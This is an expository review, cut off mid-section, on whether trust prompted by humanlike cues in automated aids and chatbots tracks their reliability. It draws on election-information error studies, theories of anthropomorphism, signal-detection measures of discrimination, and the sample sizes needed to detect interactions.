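# Whether trust prompted by humanlike cues tracks the reliability of automated aids

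## Humanlike cues, reliability and the question they raise

An automated aid is a system that gives advice which a person may accept or reject. Examples range from software that marks possible targets on a screen to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Designers often give these aids a face, a name, a spoken voice or a friendly manner. These humanlike cues can vary independently of the accuracy of the advice. Psychologists and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have therefore asked whether the trust that the cues prompt tracks an aid's accuracy. Their experiments began with simple decision aids and now include long conversations with language models.

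### Seven products and one kind of question

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of the voting information given by ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took common voter questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to the products word for word. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Some 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline or go on the wrong day. About one answer in three was wrong or outdated for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

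In an earlier study with a looser criterion, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, Nix (2026) similarly reported that nearly a third of the voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. One likely reason for outdated answers is that developers train each model on a fixed body of data. Anthropic notes that its model Claude does not automatically know about recent developments, though it can look them up when web search is switched on.

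Many people ask such questions. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which about half of US adults said they used chatbots and about four in ten said they used them to search for information. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, and that most people wanted information, such as how to register, rather than a recommendation.

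All these products answer in fluent, courteous prose, so the style of a single answer gives a voter little indication of whether the product is wrong one time in three or one time in ten. However, the nonprofit measured only the quality of the answers, not what voters did with them or how much they relied on them.

### Reliability, trust and reliance

Reliability is the share of an aid's advice that is correct on a given set of tasks. By the nonprofit's criteria, ChatGPT's reliability on voting logistics was about 90% and Claude's about 67%. The set of tasks matters. Across all the election questions in the study, which also covered candidates and their policies, only 5.1% of answers carried a clear factual error, so a person who judged these products by their general record would have expected too much of them on deadlines and polling places. (The criteria for an error differed somewhat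 between the two figures.)

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the aid, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is how often the person adopts the aid's advice or hands work over to it. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, an influential review from the early 2000s, describes trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about a machine. That attitude shapes an intention, which leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because the effort outweighs the benefit. People may also take advice despite reservations about the system, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. A rise in trust ratings is therefore weak evidence of a rise in reliance.

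Over-reliance means relying on an aid more than would give the best results, and under-reliance means relying on it less than that. A person over-relies on a chatbot if they copy a registration deadline from it into a calendar, never check the county's website and miss the real date. A driver under-relies on a navigation app if it once led them to a closed road and they then spend months ignoring its correct warnings about traffic. Lee and See give industrial examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

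A bad outcome does not by itself prove over-reliance. If an aid is right 99 times in 100 and checking takes an hour, following it unchecked may be the best policy even though it will sometimes fail. But a voting deadline is worth checking, because looking at an official page takes a minute or two and someone who misses the deadline may be unable to vote. Anthropic advises users to verify anything important with official sources.

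Calibration is the general term for agreement between people's trust in an aid, or their reliance on it, and the aid's reliability. Researchers measure it in several ways, which may give different results.

### The cue and the impression

A good deal of confusion in this literature comes from conflating the cues a designer adds with the impression of humanlikeness a user forms.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with the same chatbot. On a scale from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike), people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave it an average of 3.98. People in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea gave it 3.29. The researchers also asked what had made the chatbot feel human or not.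 About 32% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% its grasp of their perspective and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, which is prominent in academic scales of humanlikeness.

Some of the humanlike cues that designers try first have little effect. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) gave 1,256 people investment advice from a simulated chatbot and independently varied its picture (a computer or a human photograph), its name ("bot#156" or "David") and its manner of communication (either procedural or warm and chatty). On a seven-point scale of perceived humanlikeness, the warm manner raised the average from 3.71 to 4.00 and the photograph raised it from 3.75 to 3.95, while changing the name moved it only from 3.85 to 3.86. The eight combinations accounted for 1.6% of the variation in how humanlike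 people found the chatbot. Nearly all the rest came from differences between people or from chance.

In the same experiment, none of the three cues had a detectable effect on trust in the chatbot's competence or goodwill. Yet people who *perceived* the chatbot as more humanlike trusted it considerably more, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for trust in its goodwill. Reani and colleagues conclude that cues affect trust through how humanlike people perceive the chatbot to be. That may be right, but people who like a chatbot also tend to rate it highly on every scale, which would produce the same correlations. Even if the stronger correlation were entirely causal, the study's averages imply that a warm manner would raise trust in the chatbot's goodwill by only about 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, an effect that a sample of this size would miss about half the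 time. The experiment is therefore consistent with a small effect of the cues but doesn't support a large one.

Experiments that vary the cue itself give stronger evidence about cause than studies of people's impressions, because researchers can randomly assign cues but not impressions.

### Two starting theories

Much of this research starts from one of two theories, which lead to different expectations about humanlike machines.

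People habitually follow the same social rules with computers as with each other, a pattern that Nass et al. called "Computers Are Social Actors". In one of the better-known findings, which Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) recount, people evaluated a computer tutor more favourably in its presence than out of it, much as they would soften their opinion of a colleague who was in the room, although hardly anyone believes that a computer has feelings to hurt. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, explained such behaviour as mindless, meaning that people apply social rules and expectations, including gender stereotypes, without considering whether they fit.

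The argument needs further steps to get from politeness to trust. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) set them out in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*: people notice a social cue, apply a social rule of thumb, come to expect humanlike abilities, and so judge the machine more trustworthy. The third step, expecting humanlike abilities, looks doubtful for present-day chatbots. In a second experiment with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared their most and least humanlike chatbots. People rated the most humanlike one 0.39 points higher on humanlikeness, but ratings of competence and intelligence did not differ significantly. Carter and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis of 25 studies from 1996 to 2005, in which the presence of a humanlike face explained only about 2% of the variation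 in both ratings and behavioural measures of trust.

The rival theory is that people expect an automated aid to be nearly perfect because it is a machine. They rely on it heavily at first and react sharply when it errs, because the error breaks an expectation they never had of a human adviser. The heavy initial reliance fits the well-known finding that people sometimes prefer a computer's advice to a person's ("algorithm appreciation"). The sharp reaction fits another, that people sometimes trust computers less than would be rational ("algorithm aversion"). *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reviews both findings and reports experiments in which reliance on language models tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of error. Participants also followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers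 65% of the time. High expectations of machines could explain that gap, but so could better arguments from the language models.

The theories predict different effects from giving an aid a face or a name. If people credit a humanlike aid with extra ability out of social habit, the cue raises their expectations, and the first error should disappoint them more. If people instead expect machines to be perfect, making the aid resemble a fallible person lowers their expectations, and their trust may fall less after errors. Some experiments have found this smaller drop in trust.

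### Three predictions

From these theories, and from a more hopeful line of thought about conversation, come three predictions about reliance.

The simplest possibility is that humanlike cues make people rely more on all advice, good or bad. This is a level shift, and it does harm by leading people to accept more bad advice. If people had been relying too little on an accurate aid, the same shift would help them.

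The cues might also make people less responsive to differences in reliability. People who judge an aid by its manner may pay less attention to its record, and so rely on an aid that makes many errors nearly as much as on one that makes few. Jones and colleagues raise a similar concern that language models' agreeableness, apparent confidence and imitation of emotional connection might lead people to rely on them regardless of their accuracy.

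The optimistic prediction is that humanlike interaction improves calibration by keeping people engaged. A person in conversation may ask questions, notice hesitation and catch a contradiction that a bare recommendation would not reveal. Jones and colleagues point out that open conversation offers more information about an adviser's competence but also more room for rhetoric.

Suppose people follow 80% of the advice from a plain aid that is right 90% of the time, and 60% of the advice from one that is right 60% of the time. The table gives invented figures for what might happen when a designer makes both aids humanlike.

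| | Advice followed, aid 90% reliable | Advice followed, aid 60% reliable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain aids | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Humanlike aids, level shift | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Humanlike aids, blunted response | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Humanlike aids, better calibration | 90% | 45% | 45 points |

Under all three predictions, researchers who tested only the 90% reliable aid would find that humanlike cues raised reliance from 80% to 90%. Testing only the 60% reliable aid would help a little, since reliance would fall under the hopeful prediction and rise under the other two, but a rise alone could not separate a level shift from a blunted response. The difference in the last column distinguishes the three predictions, but researchers cannot calculate it from one level of reliability.

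Many studies of humanlike design do not vary or measure reliability. Reani and colleagues varied picture, name and manner but not the accuracy of the investment advice. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people chatted freely about non-sensitive topics, so there were no right answers against which to judge their trust. Humanlike design increased trust in some groups and not in others, but without a measure of reliability no one can tell which groups ended up better calibrated. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues had the opposite limitation. It compared assistants that were right always, half the time or never, but all of them conversed in the same way, so it cannot show the effect of a humanlike manner.

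Comparisons among commercial products cannot supply the missing evidence either. ChatGPT and Claude differ in error rate on voting questions, but also in name, tone, reputation and users, and any of these could explain a difference in how far voters rely on them. Conversation records are also limited because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they contain what users typed next but omit most of their later decisions. To tell the predictions apart, researchers have to vary the cue and the reliability independently in the same experiment and record which pieces of advice people accept, including the wrong ones.

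## What it means for trust to track reliability

A person may rely much more on a reliable aid than on an unreliable one and still not know which of the reliable aid's answers are wrong. Another person may catch many wrong answers but consult the unreliable aid as often as the reliable one. A humanlike cue could change either behavior without changing the other. It therefore helps to separate four properties of reliance: level shift, sensitivity to reliability, discrimination and speed of updating.

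### Four properties of reliance

A level shift changes reliance on good and poor aids by the same amount, so the difference in reliance between the two stays the same. That difference is people's sensitivity to reliability. Lee and See define a similar property of trust, which they call resolution. Resolution is poor when a wide range of machine capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust. A person who trusts every machine 20 points too much still has excellent resolution.

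Discrimination is how well people accept the correct pieces of advice from one aid and reject the wrong ones. A user who has read that one aid is right 90% of the time and another 60% can rely much more on the first without being able to spot a single error by either. In an intermediate case, which Lee and See call functional specificity, a person trusts a machine for some functions and not for others. For example, a voter might trust a chatbot on candidates' policies but check the deadlines it gives.

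Speed of updating is how quickly people change their reliance after new evidence, especially errors. A simple learning rule shows how it differs from sensitivity. After each piece of advice, a user moves their estimate of the aid's reliability a fixed fraction of the way towards 100% if the advice was right, or towards 0% if it was wrong. One error lowers an estimate of 90% to 72% for a fast learner (fraction 0.2), but only to about 86% for a slow learner (fraction 0.05). If the aid's true reliability drops from 90% to 60%, the fast learner will on average be halfway to the new figure after about three pieces of advice and the slow learner after about 14. Researchers who measured reliance soon after the drop would think the slow learner insensitive to reliability, but both learners end up near 60%, so researchers who waited would find no difference between them.

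Strickland et al. (2024) discuss more developed models of this kind, which predict how people's judgements of an aid's reliability change after each decision they observe. People also seem to differ in how they update these judgements. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorts people into types by how their trust changes and reports predicting a person's type with 70% accuracy. Updating faster can make trust track reliability less closely, because an aid that is 90% reliable still errs once in ten times on average, and a fast learner overreacts to each error.

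### What changes in reliance do to accuracy

Imagine a user who sorts photographs into two categories and is right 70% of the time alone. Aid A is right 90% of the time and aid B 60%. The user adopts the aid's answer on a share f of decisions, whatever its correctness, and gives their own answer on the rest. If r is the aid's reliability and s the user's own accuracy, the user's final accuracy is

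f·r + (1 − f)·s, which is the same as s + f·(r − s).

The second form shows that each extra point of reliance on A raises accuracy by 0.2 points, while each extra point of reliance on B lowers it by 0.1 points.

| Pattern | Reliance on A | Reliance on B | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain aids | 70% | 50% | 84% | 65% |
| Level shift | 80% | 60% | 86% | 64% |
| Blunted response | 75% | 70% | 85% | 63% |

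Compared with the plain aids, both humanlike patterns raise accuracy with A and lower it with B, so their effect on average accuracy depends on how often users meet each aid. If users meet A and B equally often, average accuracy is 74.5% with the plain aids, 75% with the level shift and 74% with the blunted response. If four in five decisions involve A, the figures are 80.2%, 81.6% and 80.6%, so even the blunted response does better than the plain aids. The level shift improves average accuracy only when A makes up more than a third of decisions, and the blunted response only when A makes up more than two thirds.

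Overall accuracy can improve even as people become less sensitive to reliability, because the blunted pattern in the table combines two changes. The gap in reliance between A and B shrinks from 20 points to 5, which is harmful, but average reliance rises from 60% to 72.5%, which helps whenever the aid is A. If the gap had narrowed around the same average, with reliance of 65% on A and 55% on B, accuracy would have fallen to 83% with A and 64.5% with B.

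None of these patterns comes close to the best policy for a user who cannot tell right advice from wrong. That user should always follow A, which gives 90% accuracy, and always ignore B, which gives 70%. Following an aid improves this user's accuracy only if the aid is more accurate than the user is alone. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work suggesting that an aid may do more harm than good if its reliability is below roughly 70–75%. That may be a reasonable rule of thumb for the tasks in that literature, but the formula implies a higher threshold for experts and a lower one for novices.

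### Telling right advice from wrong

The formula above assumes that the user accepts right and wrong advice equally often. People can sometimes do better. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a more general version for tasks with two possible answers. Let H be the share of correct advice that the user accepts when it contradicts their own first answer, and F the share of wrong advice that they accept in the same situation. (Where user and aid agree, it makes no difference whose answer the user gives.) If the two err independently, accuracy is

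s·r + (1 − s)·r·H + s·(1 − r)·(1 − F).

Each of the three terms corresponds to one way the user can end up right: the user and the aid were both right from the start, the user was wrong and accepted correct advice, or the user was right and rejected wrong advice. When H and F are equal, the expression reduces to the simpler formula.

In this version, discrimination can change while reliance stays fixed. A user who follows aid A in 70% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, reaches 84% accuracy. A user who accepts 80% of its correct advice and 32% of its wrong advice also follows it in about 70% of disagreements, but reaches about 89%. A measure of how often people follow the aid would not distinguish these two users.

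The usual measure of discrimination is d-prime, which comes from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The idea is that each piece of advice strikes the user as more or less plausible, that correct advice is more plausible on average, and that the user accepts whatever exceeds some threshold. D-prime is the distance between the average plausibility of correct advice and that of wrong advice, in standard deviations:

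d-prime = z(correct advice accepted) − z(wrong advice accepted).

Here z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Researchers have used d-prime this way with a simulated submarine periscope, for example.

Suppose a user accepts 90% of an aid's correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice. Their d-prime is 1.28 − (−0.25), or about 1.53. After a designer makes the aid humanlike, the user accepts 95% of the correct advice and 54% of the wrong advice, so d-prime is 1.64 − 0.10, or about 1.54. The user tells right from wrong advice about as well as before but is more willing to accept both. The criterion c, which is minus half the sum of the two z-values, measures this willingness. It falls from −0.51 to −0.87, and lower values mean the user accepts advice more readily.

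The extra willingness raises accuracy slightly with A, from 91.5% to 91.9%, but lowers it with B, from 75% to 72%. Even at 72%, the user does better with B than alone, because someone who can tell right advice from wrong can benefit even from an aid less accurate than themselves.

A conclusion can depend on the scale used. In the same numbers, the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice shrank from 50 to 41 percentage points, which looks like worse discrimination, but it did not change in z-units. The same problem arises in measuring sensitivity to reliability. If people already follow a good plain aid 95% of the time, a humanlike version cannot raise that figure by ten points, but it can for a poor aid followed half the time. The gap in reliance between the good and poor aids will then narrow even if the cue makes people equally more willing to follow both. A reported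 loss of sensitivity is therefore more convincing when reliance on the good aid is well short of 100%.

### How well people discriminate in practice

Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with an AI system, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. On average, then, they were poor at telling right advice from wrong (a d-prime of about 0.4) and markedly reluctant to take advice. The AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements and people's final answers were right in 17 or 18, so they would have done better by always adopting the AI's answer. Four of the datasets included explanations of the AI's reasoning, but these did not consistently improve discrimination or make people more willing to accept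 advice.

People can rely on an AI roughly as often as they should and still lose a good deal through poor discrimination, by following it on the wrong occasions. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a way to separate this loss from the loss due to relying too much or too little. They compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as those people do but chooses the best occasions. Any loss the ideal decision-maker suffers because of the fixed rate is due to relying too much or too little, and the real people's remaining shortfall is due to poor discrimination. In an experiment by Bansal et al. with law-school admission questions, people relied on the AI more than was optimal, but this caused very little of their loss. Nearly all of it came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.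 The main version of the calculation gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight, which inflates the loss from poor discrimination, though Guo and colleagues report the same conclusions with a more modest benchmark.

Their reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews also gives a real example of a design that affects one property but not another. Some participants saw the AI's verdict with a heatmap of the words behind it, and others saw the verdict with a statement of the AI's accuracy. The two groups lost about the same amount from relying too much or too little, but those who saw the accuracy statement lost less from poor discrimination.

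Researchers in this field disagree partly about terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) follows a common usage in which people over-rely whenever they accept incorrect advice and under-rely whenever they reject correct advice. Guo and colleagues object that this leads to contradictions. A person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the person should have followed it more. Yet most of the team's errors may come from accepting wrong advice, which the common usage counts as over-reliance. That usage labels individual mistakes, while the word "over-reliance" suggests a mistaken policy. It seems better to keep the term for relying more than would give the best results, and to report acceptance of wrong advice in those words.

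D-prime is hard to estimate for a reliable aid, because the aid gives little wrong advice with which to test people. In 20 trials with a 90% reliable aid, each participant sees only two wrong answers. D-prime becomes infinite if a participant accepts 0% or 100% of the wrong answers, or of the right ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard remedy, which adds half a case to the number accepted and one to the total. After that correction, accepting one of the two wrong answers instead of neither raises a participant's rate of accepting wrong advice from 17% to 50% and lowers their d-prime by almost one unit. Researchers therefore need many trials or many people.

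The result also depends on whether researchers count all advice or only advice that contradicts the user. A user who is right 70% of the time and ignores the aid will still match 70% of its correct advice and 30% of its wrong advice, which gives a d-prime of about 1.05. That figure reflects only the user's own skill at the task, not how they treat advice.

### Ratings, behaviour and the best policy

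Trust that seems perfectly calibrated may not lead to the best use of an aid. Suppose a user gives a trust rating of 70% to an aid that is right 70% of the time, and cannot tell its good advice from its bad. If the user alone is right 60% of the time, they should always follow the aid, which would make them right 70% of the time. Following it on only 70% of decisions, to match the rating, would make them right 67% of the time. If the user alone is right 80% of the time, they should ignore the aid, and following it on 70% of decisions would lower their accuracy to 73%.

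Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that people sometimes match their use of an aid to its reliability in this way, which is called probability matching. More often they use it less than that, because they underestimate its reliability. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants did a face-matching task with help from an algorithm that was right 95% of the time. Even those who said they trusted the algorithm did worse than it would have done alone. The more participants' trust in the algorithm exceeded their confidence in themselves, the more they tended to gain from it (a correlation of 0.32). This fits the formula, in which the value of relying on an aid depends on the difference between its accuracy and the user's.

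A rating is also not a probability. Someone who marks 70 out of 100 for "I can trust the automated detection system" may not mean that the system is right 70% of the time, so changes in ratings between conditions are easier to interpret than the level of any one rating. Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated does not solve the problem, because someone misled by a warm manner would presumably also report that their trust was about right. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* relies on such self-assessments but acknowledges that a direct test requires independent evidence of how well the system performs.

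Trust ratings predict behaviour rather poorly. Patton collected correlations between people's trust ratings and their use of, or agreement with, automated aids. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, so the ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. The average correlation may be weak partly because people use rating scales differently, and one person's 60 may be another's 80. It does not rule out that trust influences a given person's decisions.

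Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured trust and reliance as an aid's reliability changed. Participants judged whether a picture contained more blue or more orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49. After answering, they saw the aid's recommendation and could change their answer. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose in ten-point steps from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust every ten trials and received no feedback on their answers. The researchers recruited 139 people online and analysed data from 80, after excluding those whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time.

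Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups. Reliance, measured as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer, rose by about two points per block with the improving aid and fell by about three with the deteriorating one. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the groups was. Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance on a system can change independently of trust in it.

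That is a fair summary of the data, but it is less clear that people noticed the change in reliability. They may instead have had some ability to recognise correct advice. Suppose people who are right 70% of the time alone switch to the aid's answer in 50% of disagreements where the aid is right and 40% where it is wrong, however reliable it is overall. With an aid that is right half the time, they will switch in 43% of disagreements. With a perfect aid they will switch in 50%, because the aid is right in every disagreement. Reliance rises by seven percentage points, close to the size of the observed trends, although nobody has changed their opinion of the aid or their policy towards it. Holland and colleagues counted switches regardless of whether the advice was right, so their measure cannot distinguish this effect from sensitivity to the aid's reliability.

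In a follow-up, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told another 80 people after every trial whether they had been right. Trust ratings again did not follow changes in reliability, although people's accuracy did. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, by contrast, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that varied reliability and found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. So trust ratings can overstate or understate the change in behaviour, and a humanlike cue that affects ratings may not affect behaviour, or the reverse.

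### What each design can identify

Three designs are common in research on humanlike aids, and they support different conclusions.

| Design | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike and plain aids at one level of reliability | The cue's effect on reliance at that level, and on discrimination if researchers score right and wrong advice separately | Whether the effect would differ for a better or worse aid |
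| Humanlike and plain aids whose reliability falls in a fixed order | Whether reliance falls less with the humanlike aid over the session | Whether the cause is slower updating, lower sensitivity or the passage of time |
| Humanlikeness crossed with reliability | The average shift in reliance and the change in sensitivity | Speed of updating, unless researchers follow reliance from trial to trial |

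An experiment that tests only one level of reliability cannot measure sensitivity, but it can be quite informative about discrimination, since even a 90% reliable aid gives some wrong advice.

Several experiments on whether humanlike aids keep people's trust for longer lower the aid's reliability in a fixed order. This makes the effect of reliability hard to separate from the effect of time, because people also get tired, learn the task and get used to the aid as it deteriorates. Holland and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with the same colour task in which trust fell both in the group whose aid got worse and in the group whose aid improved from 50% to 100% reliability. If the researchers had tested only the deteriorating aid, they would have concluded that trust was following reliability.

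Including a plain aid that deteriorates on the same schedule removes some of this difficulty, because fatigue and practice should affect both groups alike. But a difference between the groups could still have several explanations. Suppose reliance on the plain aid falls from 70% to 50%, while reliance on the humanlike one falls from 80% to 70%. People may be slower to update about the humanlike aid, may have settled permanently at a higher level of reliance, or may have grown fond of it over the session. Extending the last block would help separate these explanations, since slow updaters would continue to reduce their reliance. Adding a group that experiences the reliability levels in reverse order would also help.

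Crossing humanlikeness with reliability means randomly assigning people to one of four aids: plain and good, plain and poor, humanlike and good, or humanlike and poor. The change in sensitivity is then a difference between two differences, which in the blunted pattern is (75 − 70) − (70 − 50), or −15 points. Statisticians call this an interaction, and they call the average effect of the cue across both levels of reliability, here 12.5 points, a main effect. Researchers also have to choose the two levels of reliability carefully. If both aids are more accurate than the unaided user, say 80% and 95% against 70%, any increase in reliance improves accuracy, and the experiment can't show the harm a poor aid might do.

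### The sample an interaction needs

The crossed design is the most informative of the three but needs far more participants than most researchers expect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why. Suppose N people are split into four equal groups, and reliance varies between people with a standard deviation of σ. The main effect compares the averages of two halves of the sample. Each average has a variance of σ²/(N/2), and these add up to 4σ²/N, for a standard error of 2σ/√N. The interaction combines the averages of all four groups. Each has a variance of σ²/(N/4), and these add up to 16σ²/N, for a standard error of 4σ/√N, twice as large.

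The interaction's standard error is twice that of the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so if the two effects are equally large, researchers need four times as many people to detect the interaction with the same statistical power. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, they need sixteen times as many.

For example, if reliance has a standard deviation of 25 points, a study of 200 people would estimate the main effect of humanlikeness with a standard error of about 3.5 points. A ten-point main effect would then have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. A ten-point interaction would need 800 people for the same chance, and a five-point interaction would need 3,200. With only 200 people, the five-point interaction would reach significance about one time in ten, and in those cases the estimated blunting would average around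 17 points, more than three times its true size.

The factor of sixteen applies when the interaction is half the size of the main effect, which is often a reasonable assumption but doesn't always hold. In the worked example, the interaction (15 points) is larger than the main effect (12.5), so the factor is a little under three. The comparison also changes if researchers start from an earlier experiment at a single level of reliability. By the reasoning of the methods blog Data Colada, if that experiment needed 100 people to detect the cue's effect, a crossed experiment would need 400 to show that the effect disappears at another level, and 800 to show that it shrinks by 70%.

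Psychologists seldom meet these requirements. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found that the typical study had an 18% chance of detecting an interaction of ordinary size. Some researchers instead test the cue separately with each aid and infer an interaction if one result is significant and the other is not. Data Colada points out that this is a mistake, because one effect may just pass the threshold and the other just miss it even though they are practically the same size. Conversely, Holland and colleagues found two trends that were not significant but differed significantly from each other.

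Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by having each person use both a good and a poor aid while seeing only the humanlike or only the plain version. If people's reliance on the two aids correlates at 0.5, the example requires 200 participants instead of 800. But the order of the aids then matters again. In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, people who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout than people who started with the unreliable one, so researchers should vary which aid comes first.

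Many experiments on humanlike aids have used separate groups, and failing to find an interaction in such experiments is weak evidence that none exists. With 200 people in four groups and the same spread in reliance, an estimated interaction of zero would still be compatible with a loss of sensitivity of up to 14 points, which is most of the 20-point gap in the worked example.

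## Whether humanlike cues raise reliance on unreliable advice

To show that a humanlike cue makes people rely more on an aid whether its advice is right or wrong, researchers have to measure behaviour as well as ratings, and score responses to right and wrong advice separately. Few experiments do both. Those that come closest suggest that a face or a friendly manner has at most a small effect on reliance, and that people also accept much wrong advice from aids without these cues.

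### Effects on ratings

Researchers have compared interfaces with and without humanlike faces since the 1990s. Yee and colleagues (2007), in *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism*, reviewed 46 such studies and combined the results of 25 statistically. Faces had a significantly larger effect on ratings than on behaviour. Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, give the figures. The presence of a face correlated at 0.16 with people's ratings and at 0.09 with their performance, so it explained about 2.6% of the variation in ratings and 0.8% of the variation in performance. (The figure of about 2% for both, which Carter and colleagues give, hides this difference.)

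A face raised ratings by about a third of a standard deviation and performance by less than a fifth. Performance is only a rough guide to reliance, because performing a task is not the same as accepting advice. If the effect on reliance is similar to the effect on performance, and reliance varies between people with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a face would raise reliance by four or five points. Researchers would need about 480 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

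A more recent meta-analysis, *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025), found that humanlikeness affected trust more when agents acted as servants than as collaborators, and more in studies of remote interaction than of face-to-face interaction. Pooled results can overstate the effect of the cues themselves if they include studies of people's impressions. In the experiment by Reani and colleagues, people's impressions predicted trust even though the cues had no detectable effect on it.

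An early experiment on language models shows that the effects on ratings can be selective. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 people in the United States ask a simulated language model 20 prepared questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone received the same answers, but half only read them, while the other half also heard a synthetic voice speak them. The researchers also varied whether the answers began with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

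People who heard the voice found the system more humanlike and rated its answers as more accurate, but they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall and were no less likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere. The word "I" had no general effect on these ratings, but it made answers about medications seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate. Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" may make a system sound like an expert on medications but like someone giving an opinion on careers, though they call the explanation for medications speculative.

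The voice's effect on perceived accuracy is fairly good evidence that a cue can change how reliable people believe advice is, even when its content stays the same. But the voice delivered every answer a second time, so repetition or closer attention may have contributed to the effect. The experiment recorded only ratings, and people's stated intention to check the answers did not change, so it gives little reason to expect that they would have acted on more of them.

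Effects on ratings may also vary by country. In their six-country experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied a chatbot's design cues (a name, a human emoji, informal language and an uneven reply speed) and its sociability cues (more warmth, more empathy and follow-up questions). Humanlike versions raised people's stated trust in the chatbot in Brazil, but the version with humanlike design and little sociability lowered it in Japan.

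These national differences are weaker evidence than they may appear. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call them exploratory, because each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to reliably detect only effects of 0.4 standard deviations or more. They also made 108 comparisons (three humanlike versions, six outcomes and six countries), of which about five would reach the usual threshold for significance by chance. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of research on chatbots, found that humanlikeness influenced trust more in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, and less as individualism increased. That pattern would suggest a more favourable response from the Japanese participants than from the Americans or Germans, which is not what the study found. It seems reasonable to conclude that the effect differs between groups of people, but the evidence does not yet show which countries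 have the larger effect.

### A doctor's photograph on a diabetes aid

Pak and colleagues tested whether a picture could change people's use of an aid as well as their opinion of it. They recruited 45 students aged 18 to 26 and 45 adults aged 64 to 83. None had diabetes, but all were asked to imagine that a doctor had just diagnosed them with it. Each person answered 30 four-choice questions about managing the illness. A third of each age group worked without help, a third saw advice from a simulated smartphone app illustrated with gears, and the rest saw the same advice with a photograph of a smiling young female doctor instead of the gears.

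The app was right on 20 of the 30 questions, a reliability of 67%. It made its first error on the eighth question, so participants had some time to build up trust. The researchers told them that the app was not always reliable, and after each question the computer showed them whether their answer was right.

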